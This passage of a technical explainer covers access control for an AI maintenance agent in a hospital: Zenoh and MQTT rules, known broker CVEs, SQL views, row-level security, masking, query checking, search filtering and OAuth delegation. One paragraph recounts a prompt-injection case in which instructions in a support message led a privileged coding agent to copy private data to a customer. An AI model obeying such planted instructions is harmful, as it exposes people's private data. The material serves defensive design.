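    "key_exprs": ["north/*/room$*/temperature"] }
]
```

A query for `north/ward3/**` now fails because it covers more than the allowed pattern, `north/*/room$*/temperature`. The agent can't read a diagnosis by sending a broader query. If someone connects the agent through a different network and it no longer matches the subject in its rule, it loses access instead of gaining it.

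If the rule that lets the agent receive temperatures didn't specify a direction in `flows`, it would also apply to incoming messages, and the agent could publish false temperatures with `put`.

One drawback of the design is that the overlap test can refuse harmless requests, because it considers every possible key and not only the keys in use. Suppose some other software applies the test to a prohibition on `north/*/patients/**`, and the agent asks for `north/*/*/temperature`. Both patterns match `north/ward3/patients/temperature`, so the software has to refuse the request even though nobody publishes anything there. The agent can ask for `north/*/room$*/temperature` instead, since a chunk that starts with `room` can't be `patients`.

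Default deny also means that everything else on the router, including sensors, patient monitors and stores, needs rules for the messages it sends and receives. An existing hospital system would probably break a few times before someone had written them all. Zenoh's advice is to choose whichever default needs fewer rules, since each extra rule takes time to check. Its own example and a workshop exercise from ZettaScale Labs both allow messages by default. That's reasonable advice about speed, but a system that holds diagnoses shouldn't choose its default on speed alone.

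A system can skip the request check, accept any pattern and remove forbidden items at delivery. This is convenient for an agent that doesn't know the names in advance, and it keeps the diagnoses safe if the delivery check works. But the agent may mistake what remains for the whole answer. If it asks for `north/ward3/**` to find out whether the ward is busy and receives only temperatures, it might conclude that there are no patients and schedule drilling. A clear refusal or a note that the answer is incomplete avoids this.

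These rules apply only in the program that loads them. The *Access Control* page of Zenoh's protocol specification leaves the rule format, the evaluation method and the identity model to each implementation, so the hospital can't assume a policy it tested on one implementation will behave the same way on another. Zenoh programs can also discover each other on a network, and according to the manual, the resulting connections can change unpredictably. If the agent connects directly to the patient store, the router's rules never run, so the store needs its own rules or the hospital has to prevent direct connections.

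### New data under an old subscription

A query ends when the replies arrive, but a subscription stays open, so if the maintenance agent subscribes to `north/ward3/#`, it will also receive the new pharmacy's data. The person who approved the subscription could check the names in use that day, but not the pharmacy's.

Chen and Wilson (2026), in *Efficient and dynamic access control with end-to-end message security for MQTT*, propose giving each new topic the security label of the first client to publish to it. A client can read the topic only if its own label is at least as high. In the hospital, the labels could be `building` and `clinical`, with neither ranked above the other. The pharmacy's program has the label `clinical`, so its topics would get that label with their first message. The agent has the label `building`, so it couldn't read them, even though their names match its subscription.

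This depends on the right program publishing first. If a `building` program publishes to one of the pharmacy's topics by mistake, the topic gets the label `building`. The pharmacy can then no longer publish there, because Chen and Wilson allow later messages only from clients with the topic's exact label. This wouldn't expose the pharmacy's data. A gateway labelled `building` that relays data from both thermostats and patient monitors would be worse, because the agent could read every new topic it publishes. Administrators can reduce these risks by assigning labels in advance to the topics they know about.

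Default deny with narrow patterns is simpler than labels and solves much of the same problem. A subscription to `north/*/room$*/temperature` will include a room added next year but never the pharmacy. Labels are more useful when the names don't show how sensitive the data is.

### Withdrawing permission while messages flow

In May 2019, the security researcher Yan Jia wrote to the committee that maintains the MQTT standard. Jia's group had found that many MQTT servers checked a client's direct requests properly but kept acting on old ones after the client lost its rights. The exchange, in OASIS's *Security Suggestions on MQTT Authorization* (2019), covers three cases:

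- A client subscribes to a topic and then loses permission to read it, but the server keeps sending messages.
- A client publishes a retained message, which the server keeps and gives to each new subscriber. The client loses permission to publish, but the server still hands the message out.
- A client leaves a will message, which the server publishes after the client's connection ends. The client loses permission to publish before then, but the server publishes the message anyway.

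Jia's example was a hotel room with a smart lock. A guest who checks out should lose all control of it, but a message the guest left with the server could still unlock the door during the next guest's stay. Jia reported that AWS IoT, IBM Watson IoT and Tuya Smart had acknowledged the findings, and that the group had successfully attacked its own devices.

Clemens Vasters of Microsoft didn't think the retained and will messages were a security issue. He argued that the server gives permission when it accepts a message, and that what happens to the message later is up to the server. On subscriptions, he said the standard doesn't require a particular authorization method. A server may recheck permissions when a client resumes a session, which is how he would do it, or disconnect the client when the rules change. He argued that the standard wasn't vulnerable "because the spec doesn't take a stance",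 but he was open to adding a non-binding note about subscriptions.

Jia agreed that the protocol wasn't at fault, but wanted it to include a warning because the problem is subtle and most developers had missed it. That seems right, because when a standard leaves a decision open, every server developer has to notice the decision, and here several large companies hadn't.

Another participant asked about a subscriber on the moon who receives a message that was already in transit when the rules changed. No server can recall that message. The participant also pointed out that most of these cases would require servers to enforce access rules at delivery, which is a much bigger commitment than checking requests.

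AWS IoT checks the `iot:Subscribe` permission whenever a client asks to subscribe, and the `iot:Receive` permission every time it delivers a message. If the hospital removes the agent's `iot:Receive` permission on Thursday, deliveries stop even though the agent subscribed on Monday. Zenoh's message types also separate subscribing from delivery.

| Access | Check on the request | Check on each delivery |
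|---|---|---|
| AWS IoT subscription | `iot:Subscribe` | `iot:Receive` |
| Zenoh subscription | `declare_subscriber` | `put`, `delete` |
| Zenoh query | `query` | `reply` |
| Zenoh liveliness | `declare_liveliness_subscriber`, `liveliness_query` | `liveliness_token` |

Zenoh's delivery checks are less help when the hospital withdraws access, because Zenoh can't change its access rules while it is running. The hospital has to edit the rules file and restart the router. The restart breaks the agent's connection, so the agent has to subscribe again under the new rules. It also interrupts every other program on that router, perhaps including patient monitors, so staff might put it off until the night shift, and the agent would keep receiving data until then.

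Both of Vasters's options have drawbacks. If the server checks access only when a session resumes, an agent that stays connected for a month keeps its old access the whole time. Cutting the connection works immediately, but it also stops the subscriptions that the agent is still allowed to have. Messages can also queue up while an agent is offline, so the server has to check them when it sends them as well as when it queues them.

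The server sends a new subscriber the last retained message on every matching topic, unless the subscriber opts out. An agent approved for future readings on `north/ward3/#` can therefore also receive values from last week. If the hospital wants the agent to see only new data, it needs a rule about publication time, which a pattern can't express.

Checking every delivery takes computing power, though this agent would need very little. If 400 rooms each send one temperature a minute, the router makes fewer than seven checks a second. Busier systems and wider patterns require more work. *Experimental Evaluation of Wildcard Subscription Impact on MQTT Broker Performance* (Radwan, Sheldon and Soule, 2026) compared exact subscriptions with `+` and `#` wildcards under increasing load. Wildcards raised delays and processor use and lowered throughput, and servers with `#` subscriptions reached their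 limit earliest. The experiment measured the work of matching subscriptions, not checking deliveries, but it gives the hospital another reason to refuse very broad subscriptions.

### How access rules have failed in practice

In 2026, a flaw in the cloud service of Meari, a company that makes cameras and baby monitors sold under many other brands, let any customer receive notifications from other people's devices. *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL* (Beardsley, 2026) traces the flaw, CVE-2026-33356, to Meari's broker, the server that passes messages between devices and customers. The broker restricted what each account could publish but didn't check whether the account owned the devices it subscribed to, so a broad wildcard subscription received messages from every customer's devices. These messages included alerts and links to camera images.

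Sammy Azdoufal, who found the flaw and presented it at the DEF CON security conference, captured 14,204 messages from 2,117 devices in five minutes, according to *The $1.87 Billion Blind Spot in Your Nursery* (Cohen, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors and Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws* also reports thousands of messages from more than 2,000 cameras through a single regional broker. Both reports rely on Azdoufal's own account. Cohen puts the number of registered devices at 1.1 million, so Azdoufal saw about 0.2% of them. But five minutes on one broker would only show the devices that happened to send something, so the total number exposed was probably much larger.

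To fix the flaw, the broker has to compare each requested pattern with the devices the account owns and refuse any pattern that covers other devices. Meari had some warning about wildcards. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11757* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in the same cloud service, published in October 2025. The service failed to sanitize the topics that users supplied, so a wildcard could also bring in other people's messages. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-11757 (GCVE-0-2025-11757)* (2025), the company didn't respond when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tried to coordinate a fix.

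At Meari the rule was missing, but a server can also fail to apply a rule that an administrator wrote correctly. NATS (2026) disclosed in March that its server didn't apply access rules on names in the `$MQTT.>` branch, which let MQTT clients get around the rules on MQTT data. The flaw, CVE-2026-33217, affected versions before 2.11.15 and 2.12.6 and had no workaround, so administrators had to upgrade. They might have found the problem by trying a forbidden request through each protocol the server supports, but not by rereading the rules.

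An older flaw in Mosquitto, a widely used MQTT broker, came from rules that contain a placeholder for the client's name. An administrator can write one such rule to give every client its own branch, and the broker fills in the name when a client connects. But some clients could choose their own names, and if a client chose a wildcard character, the rule covered many branches instead of one. Version 1.4.12 fixed this flaw, CVE-2017-7650, by preventing clients with `#`, `+` or `/` in their names from sending or receiving messages under such rules.

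Rules can also expose data when the software has no flaw. Radwan and Sheldon (2026), in *Experimental Quantification of Authentication Enforcement Correctness and ACL Misconfiguration Impact*, tested an MQTT system at the University of Idaho with deliberately overbroad access rules. Of 100 operations, 22 reached topics outside the intended scope. The broker applied the rules correctly, and all the extra access came from wildcards that matched too many topics.

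The 22% depends on the rules and operations that the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens elsewhere. With looser rules it could have been 80%. The contrast with their authentication test is more useful. The broker accepted none of 100 unauthorized attempts in each configuration, which puts the true rate of false acceptances below 3% at 95% confidence. But authentication did not stop a legitimate client from reading too much.

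To check for this kind of mistake, an administrator could list the hospital's real keys, mark the ones the agent should be able to read, and compare them with what the agent receives when it asks for `north/**`. The list should include a few invented keys for things that don't exist yet, such as a pharmacy on ward 3.

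## How can a store that answers queries be held to permitted data?

A rule on names works when the name determines what comes back, but some programs on a Zenoh network compute their answers. A queryable is a computation that a program registers at a key expression. Another program runs it by sending a request that matches the expression. A storage is a queryable that also subscribes to its key expression, saves what others publish there, and returns the latest value for each matching key.

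A storage is fairly easy to limit, because it can't return data it never received. If the maintenance department's storage subscribes only to `north/*/room$*/temperature`, it can't return a diagnosis in response to any request.

It's harder to limit a queryable that passes questions to a database. Say the hospital offers the `admissions` table at the key `north/admissions`. The agent sends it a selector, which is a key expression with optional parameters after a question mark:

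`north/admissions?group=ward`

`north/admissions?group=ward;diagnosis=tuberculosis`

Routers ignore the parameters, so a rule on names has to either allow both requests or refuse both. The queryable receives the whole selector and has to check the parameters itself.

Zenoh's conventions for parameters can cause errors in that check. Any character can be URL-encoded, so `%74uberculosis` means the same as `tuberculosis`, and the check has to decode values before it compares them. Zenoh doesn't define what happens when a parameter appears twice. A check might read the first `ward` while the database uses the second, so Zenoh recommends returning an error. A yes-or-no parameter counts as false only if it is missing or has the value `false`, so `names=no` turns the names on.

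A queryable that refuses a request should send an error. The *Entities* page of Zenoh's specification allows a queryable to send no replies, but then the agent can't tell a refusal from an empty table.

The simplest fix is to reject all parameters. The hospital could register a queryable at `north/reports/ward_counts` that always runs the same count. The name then determines what comes back, so the router's rules work as they do for a thermostat. But someone will soon want the counts by week or by floor, and a programmer would have to write each new report. If the agent is to write its own queries, the database has to enforce the limits.

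### Views, row policies and masks

Suppose each row of the table `admissions` holds a patient number, a site, a ward and a diagnosis. Ordinary SQL permissions are too coarse for this table, because the SQL standard only allows access to be granted to all of a table's rows or none (Kabra, Ramamurthy and Sudarshan, 2006, *Redundancy and information leakage in fine-grained access control*).

A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, and it suits the hospital's rule well:

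```sql
CREATE VIEW ward_counts AS
  SELECT site, ward, COUNT(*) AS patients
  FROM admissions GROUP BY site, ward;

GRANT SELECT ON ward_counts TO maintenance_agent;
```

The agent gets permission to read the view `ward_counts` but no permission on the underlying table, `admissions`. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the agent can still query the view because the database normally checks the view owner's permissions on the table, not the agent's. The agent can't count tuberculosis patients because the view has no diagnosis column to filter on.

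Row-level security takes a different approach. The agent queries the real table, and the database adds a condition to every query:

```sql
ALTER TABLE admissions ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY north_only ON admissions
  FOR SELECT TO maintenance_agent
  USING (site = 'north');
```

If the agent now runs `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions`, the database counts only the rows where `site = 'north'`. According to Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, the database skips every row for which the condition isn't true. A row with no site therefore stays hidden. The main attraction, according to the notes in *PostgreSQL Row Level Security*, is that developers no longer have to remember to include the condition in each query.

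This policy would still give the maintenance agent too much access, because it restricts rows but not columns. The agent could read every diagnosis at the north site.

Row policies are also easy to get wrong. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that tables have none by default, so anyone with ordinary permission on a new table can read all of it. Adding a policy can also widen access. In PolarDB, an Alibaba Cloud database with the same kind of policies as PostgreSQL, a row passes if it meets any one of the default "permissive" policies. An administrator who adds `USING (ward = 'ward3')` to limit the agent to one ward would give it access to ward 3 at every site. To narrow access, the new policy has to be "restrictive", since a row must pass all policies of that type.

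A mask hides a column's values and leaves the rows in place. It may fail to hide much if the database applies the agent's filter to the real values and masks them afterwards. Consider this query:

```sql
SELECT patient_id, diagnosis FROM admissions
WHERE diagnosis = 'tuberculosis';
```

If an agent filters for a diagnosis of "tuberculosis", the answer might be `p81, [REDACTED]`, which reveals the diagnosis the mask was supposed to hide. Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies*, the manual for a gateway between agents and their tools, warns of this and advises administrators to withhold the query tool from any caller who must not learn which records exist. Administrators can also put the mask inside a view, with `'[REDACTED]' AS diagnosis`, so that the filter compares "tuberculosis" with the placeholder and finds nothing.

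Redpanda can also replace a value with its SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length code computed from the value, so that an agent can match equal values without seeing them. This is reasonable for long random identifiers but a poor choice for diagnoses. Diagnosis codes come from published lists, so anyone could hash a list and find the code that matches p81's hash. Mixing extra random data into each hash, called salting, would make this harder, but Redpanda doesn't yet support it.

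### Credentials that skip the rules

In PostgreSQL, superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always skip row policies. A table's owner normally does too, unless the owner opts in with `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. Developers can easily give an agent such an account by accident, because the account that creates the tables owns them, and developers often use the same one to run the application.

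In 2025, security researchers showed how an agent can leak data when its credential bypasses row-level security. They used such a privileged credential to connect a coding agent to a PostgreSQL database hosted by Supabase, and they put instructions for the agent in a customer's support message. When the agent read the message, it copied private data from another table to a place where the customer could see it. Row policies could not have prevented this because they did not apply to the agent's queries.

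Supabase responded by advising developers to connect agents in read-only mode and keep them away from production data. It also wrapped query results in a warning to the model not to follow instructions inside them. Read-only mode would have stopped this attack, since the agent had to write the stolen data back into the database. But an agent with a privileged read-only credential can still read every row, and it may have other ways to send data out. The model may also fail to follow the warning, as with any other prompt. A credential that can't bypass the access policies would fix the cause, provided the policies were correct.

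Functions can open a smaller hole of the same kind. A PostgreSQL "security-definer" function runs with its owner's privileges, so it can reach rows that its caller can't. If a database administrator wrote one called `find_bed(patient)` for the nurses and left it open to everyone, the maintenance agent could call it too. The hospital should log in with the agent's credential and try some forbidden queries, because a test from an administrator's account won't show what the agent can reach.

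### Rewriting a query or refusing it

With row-level security, the agent gets an answer to every query, whether or not it is the answer to the question it asked. Under the `north_only` policy, the agent might ask how many patients are at the south site:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions WHERE site = 'south';
```

The database returns 0 no matter how many patients it contains. The agent may mistake this filtered answer for a complete one, as it may when items are removed at delivery.

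*Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways for a database to handle such a query. In the Truman model, the database silently rewrites each query so that it covers only the user's own part of the data. The model is named after a film about a man who doesn't know his world is a stage set. In the non-Truman model, the database either runs the query unchanged or refuses it and notifies the user. Slides from the University of Washington (2007) describe the two models as filtering and denying.

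Byun (2004), in *Access Control by Query Modification*, illustrates the Truman model with a student who may see only their own grades. If the student asks for the average grade, they get their own average, with no indication that it isn't the class's. Byun traces query rewriting to Stonebraker and Wong in 1974, where averages also caused problems. One option was to leave averages over a whole table unrestricted but apply the user's limits to any average with a filter. A user limited to the toy department could then ask for the average salary and get the figure for the whole company, but adding a filter that every employee passes would change the answer to the toy department's average.

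The non-Truman model needs a test to decide which queries to allow. An administrator writes authorization views, which define what the user may see, and the user writes queries on the ordinary tables. A query is unconditionally valid if another query that uses only the views gives the same answer on every possible database.

With `ward_counts` as the only authorization view, the query `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions` is valid because adding up the ward counts gives the same number. A query that counts tuberculosis patients is invalid because two databases can have the same ward counts but different tuberculosis counts. For example, they might differ only in p81's diagnosis, tuberculosis in one and a broken leg in the other. No query on the view could return the correct count for both.

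This test can be too strict. *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, by Zhang and Mendelzon, gives the example of a view that lets an employee see progress reports for the projects they work on. The employee asks who has reported on both XP1 and XP2. The view can't answer this on databases where the employee doesn't work on those projects, but a refusal seems unreasonable if the employee does work on both. The paper therefore uses a looser test, conditional validity, which requires Q and Q′ to agree only on databases where the views have their current contents. A refusal doesn't leak anything, because the decision depends only on views that the employee may already read.

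The looser test takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Mendelzon prove that the underlying problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, even for simple queries that only select and join. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than the better-known NP-complete ones. The number of cases the paper's method produces can grow exponentially with the size of the query and the views' contents.

### How Blockaid checks queries

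Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) built Blockaid, a non-Truman system fast enough for existing web applications. It sits between the application and its database and reads a policy made up of views. It also keeps a trace of the earlier queries and answers in the same web request.

The trace matters because applications often check permission with one query and fetch the data with the next. In a hospital version of their example, a contractor may see the details of repair jobs assigned to them:

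```sql
SELECT * FROM assignments WHERE contractor_id = 7 AND job_id = 5;
SELECT notes FROM jobs WHERE job_id = 5;
```

If the first query returns a row, contractor 7 has the job, so Blockaid allows the second query. If the application had sent only the second query, Blockaid would have blocked it even if the contractor had the job, because the trace would have contained no evidence of that.

Formally, let the trace contain queries Q₁, …, Qₙ with answers O₁, …, Oₙ. A new query Q complies with the policy if Q(D₁) = Q(D₂) for every pair of databases D₁ and D₂ that meet these conditions:

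- V(D₁) = V(D₂) for every view V in the policy.
- Qᵢ(D₁) = Qᵢ(D₂) = Oᵢ for every earlier query.

In other words, if two databases look the same through the views and fit everything the application has seen so far, the new query must not tell them apart. For each query, Blockaid goes through these steps:

1. It looks in a cache for an earlier decision that covers the query. If it finds one, it lets the query through.
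2. Otherwise, it writes a logical formula that says "two such databases exist and Q gives different answers on them". It passes the formula to several SMT solvers, programs that work out whether a formula can be true.
3. If a solver proves that the formula can't be true, the query complies. Blockaid sends it to the database unchanged and saves a general version of the decision, such as "a contractor assigned to a job may read its notes".
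4. If a solver finds that the formula can be true, or if all the solvers run out of time after five seconds, Blockaid returns an error.

No program can answer this question for every possible query, so Blockaid has to reject a query when it can't determine the answer. It could therefore reject some harmless queries, but it rejected none in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Blockaid was tested on five pages each from a social network, an online shop and a course-management system. When the cache held all the decisions, the median page took 2% to 12% longer to load than it did without Blockaid. With the cache off, pages took up to 236 times as long. The shop's order page loaded in 164 milliseconds without Blockaid, 173 milliseconds with Blockaid and its cache, and 39 seconds with Blockaid but no cache.

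Each application needed only 19 to 96 lines of code changes. Writing the policies took longer. The shop's policy alone took one person about a month, mostly to work out what the rules should be. The work also revealed two access bugs in the course system, one of which let students download a handout before the teacher released it.

The cache would probably help an agent less than a web application, because an application repeats the same few kinds of query while an agent keeps writing new ones. But a single check often takes hundreds of milliseconds, and the slow pages were slow because they needed many checks. One check might add little to the seconds an agent already spends waiting for its language model.

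A bigger problem for the hospital is that Blockaid, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, doesn't support `GROUP BY`, so it can't handle the ward counts. It also treats a request for a sum as a request for every value in the sum, so an agent allowed to see only totals wouldn't get them.

Ordinary views with ordinary permissions are likely the better choice here. Zhang and colleagues note that they can express the same policies as Blockaid, but programmers have to name the right view in each query. That is a lot of work for an application with hundreds of existing queries. An agent has no old queries to rewrite, and its tool description can list the views. If the agent queries `admissions` directly, the database rejects the query with a clear error, much as in the non-Truman model.

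The tool description should list only the permitted views, because the names of tables and columns can be sensitive too. A column called `hiv_status` reveals that the hospital records HIV status, even if the agent can't read the column's values. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks that reconstruct a hidden database structure by probing the model that writes the queries.

### Searching documents

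The maintenance manuals need a different kind of limit, because a document search has no SQL to check. Many agents search using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software computes an embedding for each passage and one for the agent's question, then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

The hospital doesn't need a filter if the collection contains only manuals, but it does once someone adds incident reports and clinical letters to the same index. The software can remove forbidden passages before it ranks the rest, or rank everything and then remove them from the top results.

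Filtering after ranking is easy to add to an existing search, but it can leave the agent with few results or none. Suppose the agent may read 10% of the passages and the search returns the closest ten. If permitted passages are as likely to rank highly as any others, only one of the ten will be permitted on average, and the chance of getting none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A question about boilers would return more permitted passages, since the best matches are probably in the manuals. Fetching the closest 100 before filtering also helps.

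Gaps in the results can also leak information. If the agent searches for "p81 tuberculosis" and gets four results where it normally gets ten, it can infer that six forbidden passages are close to those words. The search should keep going until it has ten permitted passages, and it shouldn't report how many it removed. It should also withhold the similarity scores of removed passages, because scores can reveal whether a particular document is in the collection (Lahjouji and Colaco).

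Filtering before ranking avoids these gaps, but it relies on permission labels in the index. If the hospital revokes the agent's access to a document on Thursday and the index updates on Sunday, the agent can still find the document for three days. Filtering first can also make the search slower or less accurate. Fast indexes follow links between similar passages instead of comparing the question with every passage, so they may miss good matches when most of the linked passages are forbidden.

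For the hospital, it makes sense to filter before ranking and then check the current permissions of the few passages that remain. A separate index for the manuals would be simpler still.

Permission filters usually allow or block whole documents, so they won't catch a mention of p81's diagnosis in a repair report about a failed heart monitor. The index needs the same protection as the documents because attackers can sometimes recover a passage's text from its embedding.

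### When a tool renames a field

Sometimes the hospital can't change the store at all. A supplier's room-booking service might return this for room 12:

`{"room": "12", "temperature": 21.5, "occupant": "p81"}`

The hospital can remove the `occupant` field by putting a gateway between the service and the agent. Redpanda's gateway does this for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An administrator chooses whether to keep, mask or drop each field. The gateway can also restrict the arguments the agent sends, for instance to a list of allowed values. This would deal with the risky parameters in a Zenoh selector if the agent reached the store through a Model Context Protocol tool.

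One day the supplier renames `occupant` to `patient`. What happens next depends on the type of rule:

| Rule | After the rename | When the room is empty and the service omits the field |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: drop `occupant` | The gateway refuses the call | The gateway refuses the call |
| Absence-safe: drop `occupant` | `p81` reaches the agent | The agent gets the other fields |
| Allowlist: keep only `room` and `temperature` | The gateway drops `patient` | The agent gets the other fields |

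A strict rule fails closed, meaning it blocks access when something goes wrong, but it also blocks harmless calls when the field is missing for an ordinary reason. An absence-safe rule accepts a missing field, so it fails open after a rename. Rules created in Redpanda's web form are absence-safe by default, while rules written directly in YAML, its configuration format, are strict. Two administrators could write what looks like the same rule and get opposite results when the field is missing.

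Redpanda says that its policies fail closed, meaning the gateway denies a call if it can't enforce a rule. This doesn't protect against the rename, because the gateway can still enforce the absence-safe rule, which then has nothing to remove.

The allowlist is the best option for the hospital because it blocks every field that isn't on it. If the supplier renames `temperature`, the only effect will be that the agent loses those readings.

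Redpanda's filters for lists have a similar gap. A filter might keep only the records where `site` is `north`, and it drops any record without a `site` field. But if the supplier renames the list, the filter can't find it and does nothing, so records from every site can get through. The gateway can preview a sample response after the rules run. Administrators can edit the sample, so they could rename each field and list in turn to see what reaches the agent.

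## How does an agent receive permission, and how is it narrowed?

The credential sent with a request determines what data the hospital's router, database and gateway release. So far, that credential has belonged to the maintenance agent alone. But the agent usually works for a user, and a contractor may be allowed to see less of the hospital's data than the facilities manager. The hospital can log the agent in as the user, as the agent itself, or as the agent acting for the user. This choice determines what happens when the contractor asks how full ward 3 is.

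### Whose login the agent uses

If the agent uses the contractor's own login, servers treat it as the contractor. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, calls this impersonation. The database refuses the agent's request for the ward count because the contractor has no right to it, but the agent can now reach the contractor's invoices and email.

A service account gives the agent its own fixed permissions, whoever is asking. The logs show that the agent made the request but not for whom. The contractor can also get the ward count by using the agent's permissions, as in Hardy's story of the compiler. This arrangement suits jobs that have no user, such as a nightly check for cold rooms.

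Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and each request also names the person it is working for. A server can then apply both the agent's limits and that person's.

| Arrangement | Who the server sees | Whose limits apply | The contractor asks for the ward count |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's login | The contractor | The contractor's | Refused |
| Service account | The agent | The agent's | Answered |
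| Delegation | Both | Both, and the task's | Refused |

### Working out the effective scope

Let U be what the user may do, A what the agent may do and T what the current task needs. Under delegation, the agent's effective scope should be

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose the contractor tells the agent, "Find out why room 12 is too warm, and whether ward 3 is quiet enough for repairs on Thursday."

| Data | Contractor | Agent | Task | Result |
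|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 12's temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Maintenance manuals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Room 12's door sensor | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Ward counts | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Room 14's temperature | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

For the sensors, the three limits could be these patterns:

- U is `north/ward3/room$*/*`
- A is `north/*/room$*/temperature`
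- T is `north/ward3/room12/*`

Comparing the three limits chunk by chunk and keeping the narrowest choice each time gives `north/ward3/room12/temperature`. This shortcut doesn't always work for patterns with `**`. For example, the keys that match both `**/a/**` and `**/b/**` are those that contain `a` and `b` in either order, and no single pattern describes them. It is simpler to keep the three limits separate and accept a request only if all three include it.

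The intersection can be too strict. The hospital gave the agent the ward counts so that the agent could plan noisy work, but it can't use them to answer a contractor who wants to do the same. Letting the agent use the counts without repeating them would rely on the model's discretion. A better fix is a separate view that lists only the quiet weeks, which contractors may read.

T changes with every task, so the hospital could take it from the repair ticket. For a ticket about room 12, a fixed rule could give the agent access to that room's readings, without using a model to decide what the task needs.

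This narrowing fails if the agent has a second credential. An agent with n credentials can use any of them, so it can reach E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ, where Eᵢ is the effective scope under credential i. If the developers leave the service account's password in the agent's settings, the agent can use it to bypass the contractor's limits.

### What an OAuth token can express

OAuth is the usual way to give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The user approves the access on a page run by an authorization server, which then issues an access token. The program attaches the token to each request, and the server that holds the data checks the token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them.

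A token lists its permissions as text labels, which OAuth calls scopes. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification uses `files:read` and `files:write` as examples. If the contractor may read only ward 3's repair reports, `files:read` is too broad because it doesn't specify a ward. The hospital could create `ward3:files:read`, but the number of labels grows quickly. With 400 rooms, three sensors in each, and separate labels for reading and writing, the sensors alone would need 2,400 labels, more than anyone would read on a consent page.

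Combining scopes and servers in one request can also give the agent more access than it needs. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several scopes at several servers is a request for every scope at every server. Suppose an agent needs to read temperatures from the thermostats and write repair tickets. If it requests `read` and `write` for both the thermostats and the tickets, its token will also let it change the thermostats.

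A token can name its audience, which is the server that should accept it. Without an audience, a boiler supplier that receives the agent's token on its server for manuals could copy the token and use it to read the hospital's sensors. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines a `resource` parameter that the agent uses to tell the authorization server where it will use the token. The authorization server may ignore the parameter, though, and the standard gives it no way to confirm which resource it accepted. The sensor server therefore has to check the audience of every token itself. An audience also covers a whole server, so it doesn't limit the agent to one ward.

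Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replace the labels with structured data. They argue that scopes are good enough for reading a user's profile but can't express read access to one directory and write access to one file. A request for room 12 might look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  { "type": "https://hospital.example/readings",
    "locations": ["https://sensors.hospital.example"],
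    "actions": ["read"],
    "keys": ["north/ward3/room12/temperature"] }
]
```

The hospital defines the type and its `keys` field. The authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt limit causes an error instead of being ignored. An object requests permission for every combination of its values, just as a request for several scopes and servers applies every scope to every server. The agent can avoid unwanted combinations by sending one object for reading temperatures and another for writing tickets.

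There is no standard way to tell whether one of these requests covers more access than another, because each service defines what its own fields mean. The hospital can use the inclusion test for key patterns. If the contractor has approved `north/ward3/room$*/temperature`, the authorization server can issue a token for room 12 without further approval, but it needs new approval to issue one for `north/ward3/**`.

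An agent may not know what to put in a permission request to an unfamiliar server. The authorization server can publish a list of the types it accepts, but the standard doesn't define a way to describe what each type should contain. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way to publish those descriptions and adds error messages that show the agent which details are missing.

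### Exchanging a user's token for a delegated one

Token exchange produces a token that names both the contractor and the agent:

1. The agent receives a token that identifies the contractor.
2. It sends this to the authorization server as the subject token, together with its own token as the actor token. It also names the server and the scopes it wants.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens. The contractor's token may contain a `may_act` claim, which names who may act for the contractor.
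4. If its policy permits the request, the authorization server issues a new token.

The main part of the new token might read:

```json
{
  "sub": "contractor7",
  "act": { "sub": "maintenance-agent" },
  "aud": "https://sensors.hospital.example",
  "scope": "temperature:read",
  "exp": 1791381600
}
```

Here `sub` is the contractor, `act` is the agent acting for them, `aud` is the audience and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. If the agent sends the contractor's token without its own, the result can only be impersonation.

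The standard defines these messages but leaves the policy to whoever runs the authorization server. It doesn't require the new token's permissions to be the intersection of U, A and T. An authorization server could follow the standard and still give the agent all of the contractor's permissions, so the hospital has to program the intersection itself.

### How the Model Context Protocol handles resources

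The hospital's agent may reach many of its sources through the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools that Redpanda's gateway also uses. Developers download the protocol's main software kits almost half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Over HTTP, the client (the agent's side of the connection) has to attach its token to every request, so a server can check permission each time.

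The Model Context Protocol's *Resources* specification gives each item a URI, an address like those on the web. An agent sends `resources/list` to see what is available and `resources/read` to fetch an item. A server with many similar items can also publish a URI template, such as `hospital://north/{ward}/{room}/temperature`. The template only helps the agent construct addresses. The agent can still request any URI, including one that no template produces.

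A server may shorten the list for a caller with fewer permissions. This hides sensitive names from the agent but doesn't protect the items, since the agent can still guess `hospital://north/ward3/patients/p81/diagnosis` and try to read it. Servers also mark each list as public or private to control whether shared caches may store it. If the hospital marked the facilities manager's list as public, a cache could serve it to the contractor's agent.

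The specifications use MUST for absolute requirements, SHOULD for advice that developers may depart from with good reason, and MAY or OPTIONAL for free choices.

| Measure | Level |
|---|---|
| Support authorization at all | OPTIONAL |
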